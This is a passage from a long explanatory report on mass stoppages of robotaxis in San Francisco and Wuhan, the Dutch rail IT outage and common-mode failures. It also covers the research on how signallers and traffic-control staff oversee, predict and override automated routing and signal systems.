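The real backlog may have been worse than the formula implies, because a stopped car can block other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral, though he calls this speculation. He also points to images of robotaxis blocking one another. If car A can't leave a junction until car B moves, an assistant who answers A first wastes two minutes, and A may need to send another request. Staff would have to know which car to free first, which is difficult in a system that treats each car separately.

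### Was it the software or the management?

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars. In his view, the company couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems. The earlier hotline trouble in June and the thousands of successful crossings both support this.

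The cars were designed to ask people for confirmation. Waymo says it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and is only now adapting them to the size of its fleet. With a few dozen cars, the checks take little staff time. But when hundreds of cars are in the same blackout, they send the same question to the same few people at nearly the same time. Managers should have noticed this problem before December, but the demand came from a rule in the software.

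The cars also waited in the wrong place. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that can't reach an assistant in time will typically pull over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane arguably shouldn't count as "Level 4", the industry's term for a vehicle that can drive and stop safely without human help within set limits.

Suspending service earlier would also have had drawbacks. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the March hearing that the company didn't cancel trips at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. Some people needed cars more than usual that day. One resident told Fortune that he was taking an Uber to the airport because the blackout had closed his train station. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new bookings and let existing trips finish, which would have left fewer cars on the streets at 5 pm.

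Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that cars in a regionwide outage no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also says it has given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to rank problems by urgency.

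Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, said Waymo needs more staff and a way to bring in a much larger workforce in emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Jain said Waymo can increase the number of assistants as demand rises, but Cooper did not tell the hearing how many it could add. In the example above, ten people who arrive half an hour late need 45 minutes to clear the queue, so backup helps most if it arrives within minutes.

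Having the cars ask for help less often would do more. If the share of cars that ask fell from half to one in 20, the work would occupy fewer than three assistants instead of 26. But this would remove a human check that Waymo had added for safety, so the cars would have to handle dark junctions well enough without it. It also works only for problems that someone has foreseen and programmed the system to handle.

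Waymo defends itself mainly with crash data. It told the hearing that its cars have had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If independent analysis confirms it, that large benefit would probably outweigh many traffic jams. But crash statistics don't count a patient who waits 40 extra minutes for an ambulance. A car that stays put when its software is unsure is less likely to hit anyone, but it can also block the street.

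### The Fourth of July

San Francisco's next well-documented mass stoppage came after Waymo made these changes. On 4 July 2026, crowds watched fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge and then tried to leave through the Presidio, a large park at the bridge's southern end, while the bridge was closed. Waymo cars got stuck in the jam and added to it. Some ran out of battery and stopped in the road, and tow trucks had to remove them.

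Estimates of the number of stranded cars vary. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens and quotes a witness who saw about 20. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports around a dozen, and Waymo mentioned "several". Removing them took several hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

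SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that a disabled robotaxi stopped at Lake Street and Arguello, and that a line of other robotaxis waited behind it instead of driving round. Human drivers took a while to realise that none of the cars was going to move, and the queue stretched back into the Presidio. Each robotaxi may have treated the one in front as ordinary stopped traffic, but Waymo hasn't confirmed this.

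The winter fixes would have been little use here. Marking a region as blacked out helps cars cross dark signals, but the reports describe crowds, road closures and flat batteries. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reports that Waymo partly blamed unplanned closures. An alert triggered by questions about dark signals wouldn't detect cars queued behind a broken-down one. Better coordination with the city may have helped, since Waymo says it worked with the emergency operations centre to clear its cars.

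More assistants might not have helped either. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection can't get help. Even with a connection, he said, a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. No published record shows whether Waymo's cars lost their own connections that night or whether requests piled up as they had in December. A fast answer would not have helped a car with a flat battery, which needed a tow truck that had to get through the same traffic.

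## When separate vehicles and trains depend on one service

Each driverless car in a fleet steers and brakes by itself, but all the cars may rely on the same cloud service, map, software version, mobile network or supplier. If one of these fails, many cars can stop at once even though none has broken down. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. In San Francisco, the shared weak point was a small group of people who received more questions than they could answer. In Wuhan, just over three months later, it seems to have been a computer system.

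### One failure or a hundred

Suppose a company runs 100 cars, and each fails one day in 1,000 for reasons that have nothing to do with the others, such as a flat tyre or a dirty sensor. On average, one car fails every ten days. Three or more fail on the same day about once in 18 years. The chance that all 100 fail on a given day is

(1/1,000)^100 = 10^−300

which is effectively zero.

Now suppose the cars never fail by themselves but all need one cloud service, which also fails one day in 1,000. All 100 then stop together about once every 2 years and 9 months. The average car is out of action as often as before, so a company that tracked only the availability of its cars would record 99.9% in both cases, even though the city now loses all 100 cars on the same day.

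Even if only one in 100 of each car's failures comes from the shared service, the whole fleet stops one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. That is rare, but far more likely than 10^−300. A city can therefore learn very little about the risk of a mass stoppage from the good record of individual cars.

The effect of an outage depends largely on what each unit can do without the service. If London's shared signal platform fails, each junction's controller can still change the lights.

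### The evening of 31 March in Wuhan

Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, and Wuhan is its largest market. On a Tuesday evening in 2026, its cars in Wuhan began stopping on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. Traffic police began receiving reports at about 8:57 pm (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*).

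A passenger surnamed Lu was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his robotaxi stopped in the middle of the carriageway, with lorries passing on both sides. Each time he called the number on the rear-seat screen, the system ended the call, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. He eventually got through on a separate hotline, but nobody came for nearly an hour, so he called the police. Officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 pm, more than two hours after the first reports.

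A woman surnamed Zhou waited an hour and a half on another elevated road until passing traffic police rescued her, and she still had to pay the full fare. Some calls did get through. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a passenger who pressed the SOS button, reached someone within seconds and got out. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into fast traffic.

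The police reported no injuries. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended some robotaxis.

It isn't clear what share of the fleet stopped. 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), which reports that China paused new permits for driverless cars, puts the Wuhan fleet at about 400. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000. A hundred stopped cars would be a quarter of the first figure and less than a tenth of the second. The others may have been parked, the count of stopped cars may be too low, or the fault may have affected only some cars.

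### What stopped the cars

After a preliminary investigation, the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said they were still looking into the exact cause. That description is broad enough to fit a cloud outage, a network fault or a bad software update.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost their link to the company's computers, according to Wang. He considered a fault in the driving software less likely. An automated message in Lu's car also gave a "network issue" as the cause. According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, industry insiders said an unexpected event had probably triggered a safety self-check that stopped the cars. Both explanations could be right, because losing the link might trigger the check.

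Later accounts are more definite but no better supported. In July, 数智研究社's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud and stopped under a "minimal risk" strategy, but named no source. In August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) called the event a cloud system failure.

After nearly two hours, Lu's car drove itself to the side of the road, so its steering, motor and at least some of its driving software still worked. Wang reports that the car moved only after the SOS system responded. It may therefore have been waiting for a connection or for a person, although one passenger's account isn't enough to show that this was true of the whole fleet.

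Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation, but no official finding appears to be public. Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had repaired by 5 September, according to FintecDaily. By then Apollo Go had been carrying passengers again for about a month, mainly in outlying districts.

### A railway that lost sight of its trains

Four years earlier, a computer fault stopped NS, the main Dutch passenger train operator, for half a day, although nearly all its tracks and trains were usable. NS relies on central planning systems to know where its trains and crews are and to reassign them when something goes wrong. These systems failed at 9:37 on Sunday 3 April 2022.

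The probable cause was a load balancer, a device that distributes data traffic among computers, according to *Digitaal gestrand* (COT, 2022), an independent evaluation by a Dutch crisis-management institute. The device gave no error message, and connections worked only some of the time, which made the fault hard to find.

Trains kept running for more than two hours because crews could follow the timetable without the planning systems. At about 11:00, staff at the national control centre considered what would happen if an incident disrupted the timetable. Without the systems, they would soon lose track of the traffic, as dispatchers did in the 2018 storm, and trains would get stuck between stations. They agreed to halt traffic if such an incident occurred.

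At 11:54, an overhead wire broke near Hoofddorp, on one of the busiest lines in the Netherlands. Utrecht and Schiphol stations soon had no room for more trains. The Dutch rail operator NS halted its services and had trains continue to the next station, according to *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2022), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat.

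Technicians had the equipment working again at 12:38, after three hours, but NS still couldn't see its network properly. Bell Labs Consulting's *Dutch Railways Resilience Audit* (2022) reports that at about 14:05, staff noticed cancelled trains still showing on their screens. Updates from ProRail, which manages the tracks, had not reached NS since 9:37 and were lost. Staff tried to load a complete new traffic plan at about 15:00, but this failed because of errors in NS's own software. Specialists then corrected the data by hand until 21:10, eight and a half hours after the equipment was fixed.

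NS ran no trains until Monday morning because it didn't have enough people to both start a limited service that evening and prepare for the next day.

COT considers the halt unavoidable. The rail union FNV disagreed in its *Open brief naar aanleiding van blamage treinstoring zondag 3 april 2022* (2022), arguing that NS could have run a reduced service and had no plan B. COT's findings partly support the union. NS had no plan for a long national failure of these systems, and its managers hardly considered running shuttle trains, partly because they kept hearing that the systems would soon be back.

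Regional and international trains ran all day. Their timetables are smaller and simpler, so staff can reschedule them by hand. NS once had a manual method too. Staff at each control post used a physical table to record which trains and crews had ended up there. This method had disappeared by 2022, and COT thinks it would no longer suit NS's complex, centrally controlled timetable. COT could not establish whether shuttles would have been feasible that day.

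### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is a sensible default because a car that has a blocked sensor or cannot interpret its surroundings is usually less dangerous standing still than moving. One stationary car also causes limited disruption. On a railway, signals keep other trains away from one that has stopped.

Drivers behind a stopped car have no such protection. A lorry at 80 km/h needs about 80 metres to stop, even if its driver reacts within 1.5 seconds and brakes fairly hard. On a fast elevated road, passengers in a stopped car depend on every driver behind them noticing in time.

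A rule that is reasonable for one car can also be bad for 100. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggest that Apollo Go's "safe stop" may not have fully considered how a mass failure would affect traffic. A rescue crew that expects one stranded car every ten days, as in the first example, cannot quickly reach 100. The Manhattan simulation showed that stalled cars can cut off a neighbourhood.

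The right response depends on what has failed. A car that loses its connection can't get outside help, but its cameras and brakes still work, so it can probably drive to a safer place to stop. If a company discovers that a new software version misreads red lights, every car with that version is dangerous while it moves, and it makes sense to stop the whole fleet quickly. Even then, driving a short distance to the kerb may be safer than stopping in the fast lane.

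### Driving on to a safe place

Zhu said that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over. Pulling over would have cleared the traffic lanes but not necessarily freed the passengers. Lu stayed in his car even after it reached the side of the road, because he didn't know where he could walk. The next exit would have been a better place to stop, but the car would have had to get there without a connection.

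A draft Chinese standard finished in June would require a car to manage by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 数智研究社. Since Baidu hasn't disclosed its repairs, outsiders can't tell whether Apollo Go's cars already do this.

The Dutch halt is evidence that a large fleet can move to safe places during a shared failure. COT reports that the halt went well and people could leave the trains safely, and it partly credits preparation and practice. But the trains had drivers, and the control centre had almost an hour to plan before the wire broke. Safe places can also fill up, as the platforms at Utrecht and Schiphol did. A hundred robotaxis would need 100 places to stop, and the cars would have to avoid heading for the same ones.

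### Smaller groups and working backups

A staged release limits the damage from a bad software update. The company sends the update to, say, five of its 100 cars and waits. If the update stops cars within a day, only five stop. A staged release doesn't catch faults that appear only when many cars use a service at once, and it doesn't help when existing equipment fails, as the Dutch load balancer probably did.

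The company could also borrow the Manhattan study's idea of separate networks and give each group of ten cars its own service. If each service failed one day in 1,000, at least one group would stop on about one day in 100. That is ten times as often as with a single service, but normally only ten cars would stop. The services would have to be independent, since ten services that run the same faulty software can still fail together.

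A Dutch rail failure in June 2023 shows the benefit and the limits of such divisions. A hardware fault disabled the computers at ProRail's Amsterdam control post. Trains to and from Amsterdam stopped for hours, but traffic in the rest of the country continued, according to *Evaluatie storing ProRail Verkeersleidingspost Amsterdam 4-5 juni 2023* (2023). Even so, about 4,000 people were stranded, some of them in other cities.

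How much a backup service helps depends on how reliably the system detects a failure and switches over. If the main service and the backup each fail independently one day in 1,000, both fail on the same day once in a million days. But if the switch fails one time in ten, the cars lose service about one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

NS had a backup in 2022 and at first told the government that it hadn't worked properly. According to Bell Labs Consulting, the backup was available, but nobody had set up monitoring or automatic switching for this type of fault, so people had to find the cause and switch by hand. Senior experts joined only between 11:00 and 12:00, although the supplier had agreed to call in all the necessary expertise immediately. Bell Labs Consulting recommends regular tests with every company involved and more automatic switching, which would probably have given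 the operators more control in this case.

Fixing one cause of failure doesn't stop trains from depending on a shared service. The telephone system connecting Dutch train drivers with traffic controllers failed in May 2021 and again that September for a different reason, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament.

NS has also worked on a fallback that needs much less central planning, in which trains shuttle back and forth on fixed stretches of line. An outside review found that this could keep a minimal service running when critical systems fail, but the review assessed only plans, without a trial on the railway. In September 2022, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat told parliament that preparing the fallback would take another one to two years. NS would first need a way to find its crews without the failed systems and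 to tell passengers which trains were running. In a later letter, FNV asked what the temporary solution would be until the fallback was ready.

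## What operators can see, predict and override

When the Dutch planning systems failed in 2022, staff had to handle the failure manually. Designers of automated networks usually leave such work to people. It is harder than ordinary manual control, partly because automation can hide information operators need, and partly because automation gives them fewer chances to practise.

### Five steps of a takeover

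Suppose automatic route setting is handling evening rush-hour trains at a British signalling workstation when a fault closes platform 3 at a busy station. To take over, the signaller has to notice the problem, diagnose it, choose a response, act and check the result.

She notices the closure because a colleague phones her. A gradual fault is easier to miss, because software that compensates for it also hides it, as Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). On the main street from the earlier examples, 45 seconds of green in every 90 gives a capacity of 900 cars an hour, and 850 arrive. If badly parked vans cut the flow under constant green from 1,800 to 1,500, an adaptive signal can restore the old capacity by raising the green to 54 seconds. An operator who watches only the queue sees no change. If more vans then cut the flow to 1,200 and the green can't go above 55 seconds,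 the queue grows by almost 120 cars an hour. The problem looks sudden, although the earlier rise in green time was a sign of it.

To diagnose the problem, the signaller needs to know where the trains are and what the software will do next. Her screen shows the trains but not the route the software will request next. If she had been setting routes by hand, she would already have a plan for the next few trains. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A signaller who has to take over suddenly does not have that time.

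Some problems are caused by settings that nobody at the desk understands. Rail Engineer describes a RAIB investigation into a level crossing near Witham, where staff had used a "non-stopping" setting for trains that were due to stop. Signallers didn't know that this affected the crossing's warning time. The designer of the automatic route setting had also added a rule to delay the crossing, without realising that the interlocking already did so.

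Next, the signaller has to choose a response in time. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines a "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action takes. Suppose the software will request a train's usual route into platform 3 at 5:23 pm. If blocking that route takes a minute, she must decide by 5:22, but her screen does not show this time.

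With automatic route setting, a train also keeps going unless someone intervenes, whereas with older control panels it stops unless someone sets a route for it. One signaller interviewed by Balfe called this "reverse thinking". To intervene, the signaller in the example can place a "reminder" on the screen, an electronic marker that prevents the use of a signal or piece of track, and then route the affected trains by hand.

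Finally, the operator checks whether her plan is working. According to Bainbridge, an operator who is out of practice often has to wait for the result of each action, and then can't easily tell whether a bad result comes from a system fault or her own misjudgement. The check may also depend on the equipment that failed, as it did on the Cambrian line.

### Why better automation can need better operators

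Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about factories and chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument starts with designers who consider people unreliable and automate as much as they can. This leaves the operator to watch the machine and do whatever the designers couldn't automate.

The tasks that automation leaves to people tend to be the difficult ones. When a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than normal operation. But operators gradually lose skills they don't use, along with their knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same skills.

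Automated systems are hard to monitor. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites laboratory research showing that even motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. People also can't check a fast computer's calculations as it makes them, so they can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to supervise it.

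Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may need the greatest spending on training. A signaller who steps in once an hour practises 1,760 times over 220 eight-hour shifts. In a team of ten that has one serious failure a year, each person handles about one a decade.

The argument is persuasive, but it comes from a short paper that drew on other people's studies and included no new measurements. The argument also applies less to automation that needs frequent help, such as Britain's automatic route setting, which researchers have watched people work with.

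### Ninety minutes beside a signaller

*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reports 24 observations of 21 experienced signallers at four British control centres. Each observation ran from 4:30 to 6 pm, and a researcher recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. Most observed periods went smoothly.

On average, signallers spent 48% of their time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% in quiet time, such as chatting, reading a newspaper or making tea. Planning and phone calls took up most of the rest. An intervention with the trackerball, which works like a mouse, lasted about eight seconds. At 9% of their time, signallers would have intervened roughly 60 times in 90 minutes, or once every minute and a half, on routes that the software could in principle have set alone.

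The signallers Balfe studied stayed engaged with their work. The longest anyone left the desk was just under three minutes, and in separate interviews signallers said they would leave the software alone for two to five minutes. Four found monitoring boring at times, but Balfe found no sign that their attention had faded in the way laboratory studies predict. Signallers have plenty to look at, whereas the laboratory research Bainbridge cites was about people watching sources where almost nothing happens.

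The share of time signallers spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, and their quiet time from 4% to 66%, although those at the same workstation had nearly identical traffic. One signaller intervened at very different rates on two smooth days at the same workstation, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A manager therefore can't tell from the equipment alone how closely someone is supervising it.

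### Can signallers predict the software?

After each observation, the researchers asked the signaller to rate statements about automatic route setting. All agreed that it performs well in normal running, but there was strong disagreement with the statement that it performs well during disruption. Most considered it less competent than themselves. They were fairly confident that they understood what the software does, but less confident that they understood why it does it. Their ratings of how well they could predict it varied widely and were more negative.

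*Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2011), based on ten interviews with users, likewise reports that users were generally poor at understanding and predicting the software. It adds that signallers had developed largely successful ways of coping. For example, a signaller who isn't sure which of two trains the software will send first can set the preferred route before the software acts. The signaller can then control that junction without understanding the algorithm, but this takes attention and works only if the signaller sees the conflict coming.

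According to Modern Railways, signallers have complained in the past that the route-setting software doesn't do what they would have done. The cause is partly the algorithm and partly the codes that timetable planners enter for each train. If a code is missing, the software doesn't recognise the train and the signaller has to route it, and if a code is wrong, the software may set the wrong route. One signaller described a train whose timetable sent it through a section closed for engineering work, though planners should have routed it around. Engineering work also brings extra phone calls and paperwork, so signallers are busiest when they have to correct the software most.

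Signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that they understood the software, could rely on it and trusted it. The evidence is modest. The comparison covered 19 people and tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity. Nine of the 57 tests looked significant, when about three would by chance. The comparison also doesn't show whether signallers understood the software before they began intervening less or only afterwards.

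A person's confidence in their predictions doesn't show that the predictions are right. The researchers didn't test how often signallers could correctly name the next route, though that test would be quick because the software's next action comes within minutes. Still, experienced staff who had used these systems for at least five years found them hard to predict, even though the systems follow written rules. A scheduler trained on data could well be harder to predict.

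### The case that automation frees attention

The best evidence in favour of automation comes from an earlier simulator experiment. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six expert signallers from a large London signal box on a timetable they worked with every day. Each signaller did the same half-hour exercise three times: once by hand, once with automatic route setting, and once with fixed automatic routes, which send every arriving train along the same path until someone cancels them. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. Signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well trains kept to the timetable over the whole half hour.

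| Way of working | Workload before closure | Workload after closure | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic route setting | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Fixed automatic routes | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| By hand | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |

Signallers' workload under automatic route setting roughly doubled when the platform closed, the steepest rise of the three conditions. Balfe and colleagues suggest this was because signallers suddenly had to get involved and rebuild their picture of the traffic. Even then, they rated their workload lower than when they set every route by hand on a normal day. The software kept routing trains elsewhere on the workstation while they dealt with the closed platform.

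This supports the claim that automation can improve oversight by taking away routine work. In its opinion piece, Intertraffic makes a similar case for road control centres, where software could watch the cameras while staff coordinate with emergency services and use their local knowledge.

The experiment has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Six people took part for half an hour at a time, and real disruption can get more complicated over several hours. The single performance score combines the closure with the normal running before it. The software never failed completely, so signallers never had to take over completely, the rare situation that worried Bainbridge. Performance was almost as good with the simple fixed routes. The difference wasn't statistically clear, and two signallers scored higher with the fixed routes.

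Scores also varied least between people when they used automatic route setting, which Balfe and colleagues count as a major benefit. This consistency probably helps passengers on a normal day. But *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that human variability is an indispensable asset. A signaller with an unusual approach may be the one who finds a way round a problem that is new to the software.

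Signallers also don't necessarily keep the attention that automation frees. Two of the people Balfe interviewed said automatic route setting let managers give them a larger area to control. If software halves the work per train but the signaller gets twice as many trains, the normal workload stays the same and a failure affects twice as much traffic.

### Gurugram's police take over at rush hour

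The signallers in these studies were trained to work with their software, but police officers in Gurugram, a large city next to Delhi, override a new adaptive traffic system without a set procedure. According to a September 2026 report in the Hindustan Times, the city's development authority has equipped 111 junctions with adaptive control and installed 141 cameras. An officer near the busy Vatika Chowk junction said the system copes with steady afternoon traffic but struggles in the morning and evening rush. Officers then switch to manual control to prevent kilometre-long queues.

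The cameras' short range may be part of the problem. An official said they detect vehicles within 20 to 30 metres, which is room for three or four cars in one lane. The system would then hardly distinguish a queue of five cars from a queue of 50, unless its software infers the difference from how long traffic keeps flowing during green, as SCATS does. Officers also blame motorcycles that squeeze through gaps and drivers who suddenly change lanes. Heavy dust can blur the cameras' view.

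Satyapal Yadav, an assistant police commissioner, told the newspaper that officers follow "no specific protocols" when they override the signals. They respond to what they can see, including floods and diversions that the software may not detect. Officers can intervene without a password or a phone call to a control room, which is a strong form of control that cities with more advanced systems may lack.

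The effect on the next junction is unknown because the report doesn't measure it. Suppose an officer adds 40 seconds of green for the main street. If one car passes every two seconds, 20 more get through. If the street ahead has 30 free spaces, the override clears part of a queue and does no harm there. If it has ten, the other ten cars won't fit and may block the junction. An officer who can't see the far end of the street can't tell which will happen.

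When an officer extends a green light by hand, cars reach the next signal at a different time. If that signal's software adjusts in small steps, as SCOOT does, it takes about 15 minutes to adapt to a 40-second shift in arrivals. By then the officer may have changed the lights again. Staff in the city's command centre can't predict traffic across the network well if they don't know what 20 officers are about to do, so manual control at each junction can reduce control over the city's traffic as a whole.

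A basic protocol could require an officer to tell the command centre before overriding a signal and again when handing it back. If the centre recorded those times along with the queues at neighbouring junctions, the city could learn which overrides help. An official said the aim is zero manual intervention. That seems premature while officers are still compensating for faults. Overrides could also stop because officers had lost permission to correct the system, so their absence wouldn't prove that it worked.

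### AI4REALNET and the missing trials

AI4REALNET, the European research project developing the planned assistant for railway dispatchers, also works on power grids and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, describes three levels of control. People have full control at the first level, people and software make decisions together and learn from each other at the second, and the software has full control at the third.

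In the earlier example of the freight train and the express, a dispatcher at the first level would compare the two possible train orders without help. At the second level, the assistant might recommend sending the express first, and the dispatcher might reject this because the freight train's driver is about to run out of working hours. At the third, the software would send the express first without the dispatcher's approval. A supervisor could still change the software's settings, for example by halving the weight given to freight delays, but would be unlikely to foresee every train this would affect.

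The project has built a shared display with recommendations and "what-if" tools that let operators explore the consequences of a choice. It has also defined 62 measures and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for testing workload and trust, but it has not reported results from trials with dispatchers. Mussi and colleagues, who include staff from the Swiss and German railways, say that how far human oversight is feasible remains an open question. They also warn that current AI decision aids often give people more monotonous monitoring to do.

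No published trial appears to show how often railway dispatchers catch a learned scheduler's mistakes, or how well staff in road control centres judge AI recommendations. Other evidence from 2025 and 2026, including DB InfraGO's pilot, doesn't answer either question.

Such a trial would have to count bad recommendations accepted separately from good ones rejected. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and ten are bad. Someone who accepts them all is right 90% of the time but has provided no oversight. Someone who rejects half at random catches about five bad ones but also throws away about 45 good ones. The trial should also include people working without the software, because recommendations can make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

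*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which expert instructors assess AI agents on a simulator course that a regulator has certified for trainee controllers. This is only a partial model for railways, because it tests whether the software can do the job, not whether a person can supervise it. British signallers already train on simulators, so railways could run a similar test and then add a signaller to supervise the software, with deliberate mistakes for the signaller to catch.

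### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The remedy with the longest record is letting operators switch off part of the automation. British signallers can disable automatic route setting in one area of a workstation, or block particular routes with reminders, while the system keeps setting routes elsewhere. They often use these partial controls but rarely turn the whole system off, and when they do, it is mostly during extreme disruption. In a simulator, signallers used reminders much more with automatic route setting than with the two other ways of working tested, partly to influence what the software did.

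A city could give its control room similar authority to return one district's signals to a stored plan. A district on fixed timing can send long groups of cars into a neighbouring district whose signals are still adapting, so the choice of boundary would matter. No trial reported here measures that effect. Staff would also need to know in advance who may order the switch, or they could lose the time it was meant to save.

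The evidence for showing operators a preview of planned actions is weaker but reasonable. Signallers complain that automatic route setting gives them too little information, and those who felt better informed intervened less. However, the studies didn't compare the same system with and without a preview. A preview would suit railways, where a signaller may have a few minutes to read it, but not a large network of adaptive signals, which change too often for anyone to read a full list. There, the system could show operators only unusual changes, such as a green about to reach its maximum length.

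The value of explanations is harder to judge. They should help if they give operators an accurate idea of when the software fails, but they could also make operators trust a bad decision. In the 2018 study, signallers who found the software easy to understand also had more quiet time. Balfe and colleagues note that this could affect complacency.

An alternative is to show the evidence for and against several options, so that the operator has to compare them. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, report that a power-grid control room already has such a tool, GridOptions. They say this approach reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the software, but report no measurement. *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?* also lists, among the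 requirements for railway tools, that users can make repeated changes. A dispatcher who likes most of a plan could then change the plan for one train without rejecting the rest.

Operators need alerts because nobody can watch everything, but too many are as bad as none. If each of 300 junctions raises one false alarm a day, staff get one about every five minutes, and a real fault is easy to dismiss. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal for power grids in which the software raises an alarm early when its confidence in its next action is low. This would give the operator time to prepare, but it can't help when the software is wrong and its confidence is high.

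Manual practice is the most direct remedy for skill loss. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training if that isn't practical. She advised teaching general strategies because operators can't rehearse unforeseen faults. There is little evidence from transport, although the Dutch investigators partly credited practice for the safe halt in 2022. One British signaller told Balfe that he sometimes switches off automatic route setting on quiet weekends and sets every route himself, mainly because he is bored.

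A city could do the same on purpose by running one district on stored plans for an hour each month, with staff making any changes by hand. Staff would find out whether the switch works and whether they remember how to use it. If the city also measured delays during that hour, it would learn how much its adaptive software reduces them.

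## Why cities delegate control, and who pays when it fails

An hour of manual-control practice each month delays drivers slightly every time, but helps only when the software fails. City budgets are similarly biased toward faster traffic, because it shows up in next month's figures and nobody notices a weaker fallback until it is needed.

### The price of retiming by hand

*Arterial Management Program*, guidance from the US Federal Highway Administration, estimates that retiming one junction takes 20 to 25 hours of work. A city that retimes each of its 1,000 signals every three years therefore needs four or five people working on retiming full-time.

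The guidance also gives a rule of thumb of one engineer for every 75 to 100 signals and one technician for every 40 to 50, though according to the guidance most agencies can't meet the existing staffing advice. It lists San Antonio, Texas, as running 765 signals with one engineer and three technicians. At the rule's most lenient ratios, that many signals would need about eight engineers and 15 technicians. The list covers control centres, so San Antonio may have had other staff in the field. The figures are from 2009 or earlier, and FHWA warns that such ratios ignore differences in agencies' goals.

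The U.S. Department of Transportation (2007) collected estimates of $2,000 to $3,500 for retiming one signal. At $3,000 each, a city with 1,000 signals would spend $1 million a year to retime a third of them annually. Grapevine, Texas, let a computer take over signal timing because staff adjust stored plans only "as time permits", according to the city's *Adaptive Signal Control*.

Adaptive control costs far more per junction than retiming signals by hand. U.S. DOT's *Overall Cost to Implement Adaptive Signal Control Technology in Florida* (2021) gives a range of $30,000 to $96,400, including equipment, installation, training and maintenance. The 81 junctions it lists average about $43,000, which at the older price would pay for retiming a junction by hand every three years for more than 40 years. U.S. DOT's *Capital costs for various Adaptive Signal Control Technology deployed across the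 U.S* (2015) gives $25,000 to $30,000 for SCATS and $30,000 to $60,000 for SCOOT, in 2010 dollars and excluding maintenance.

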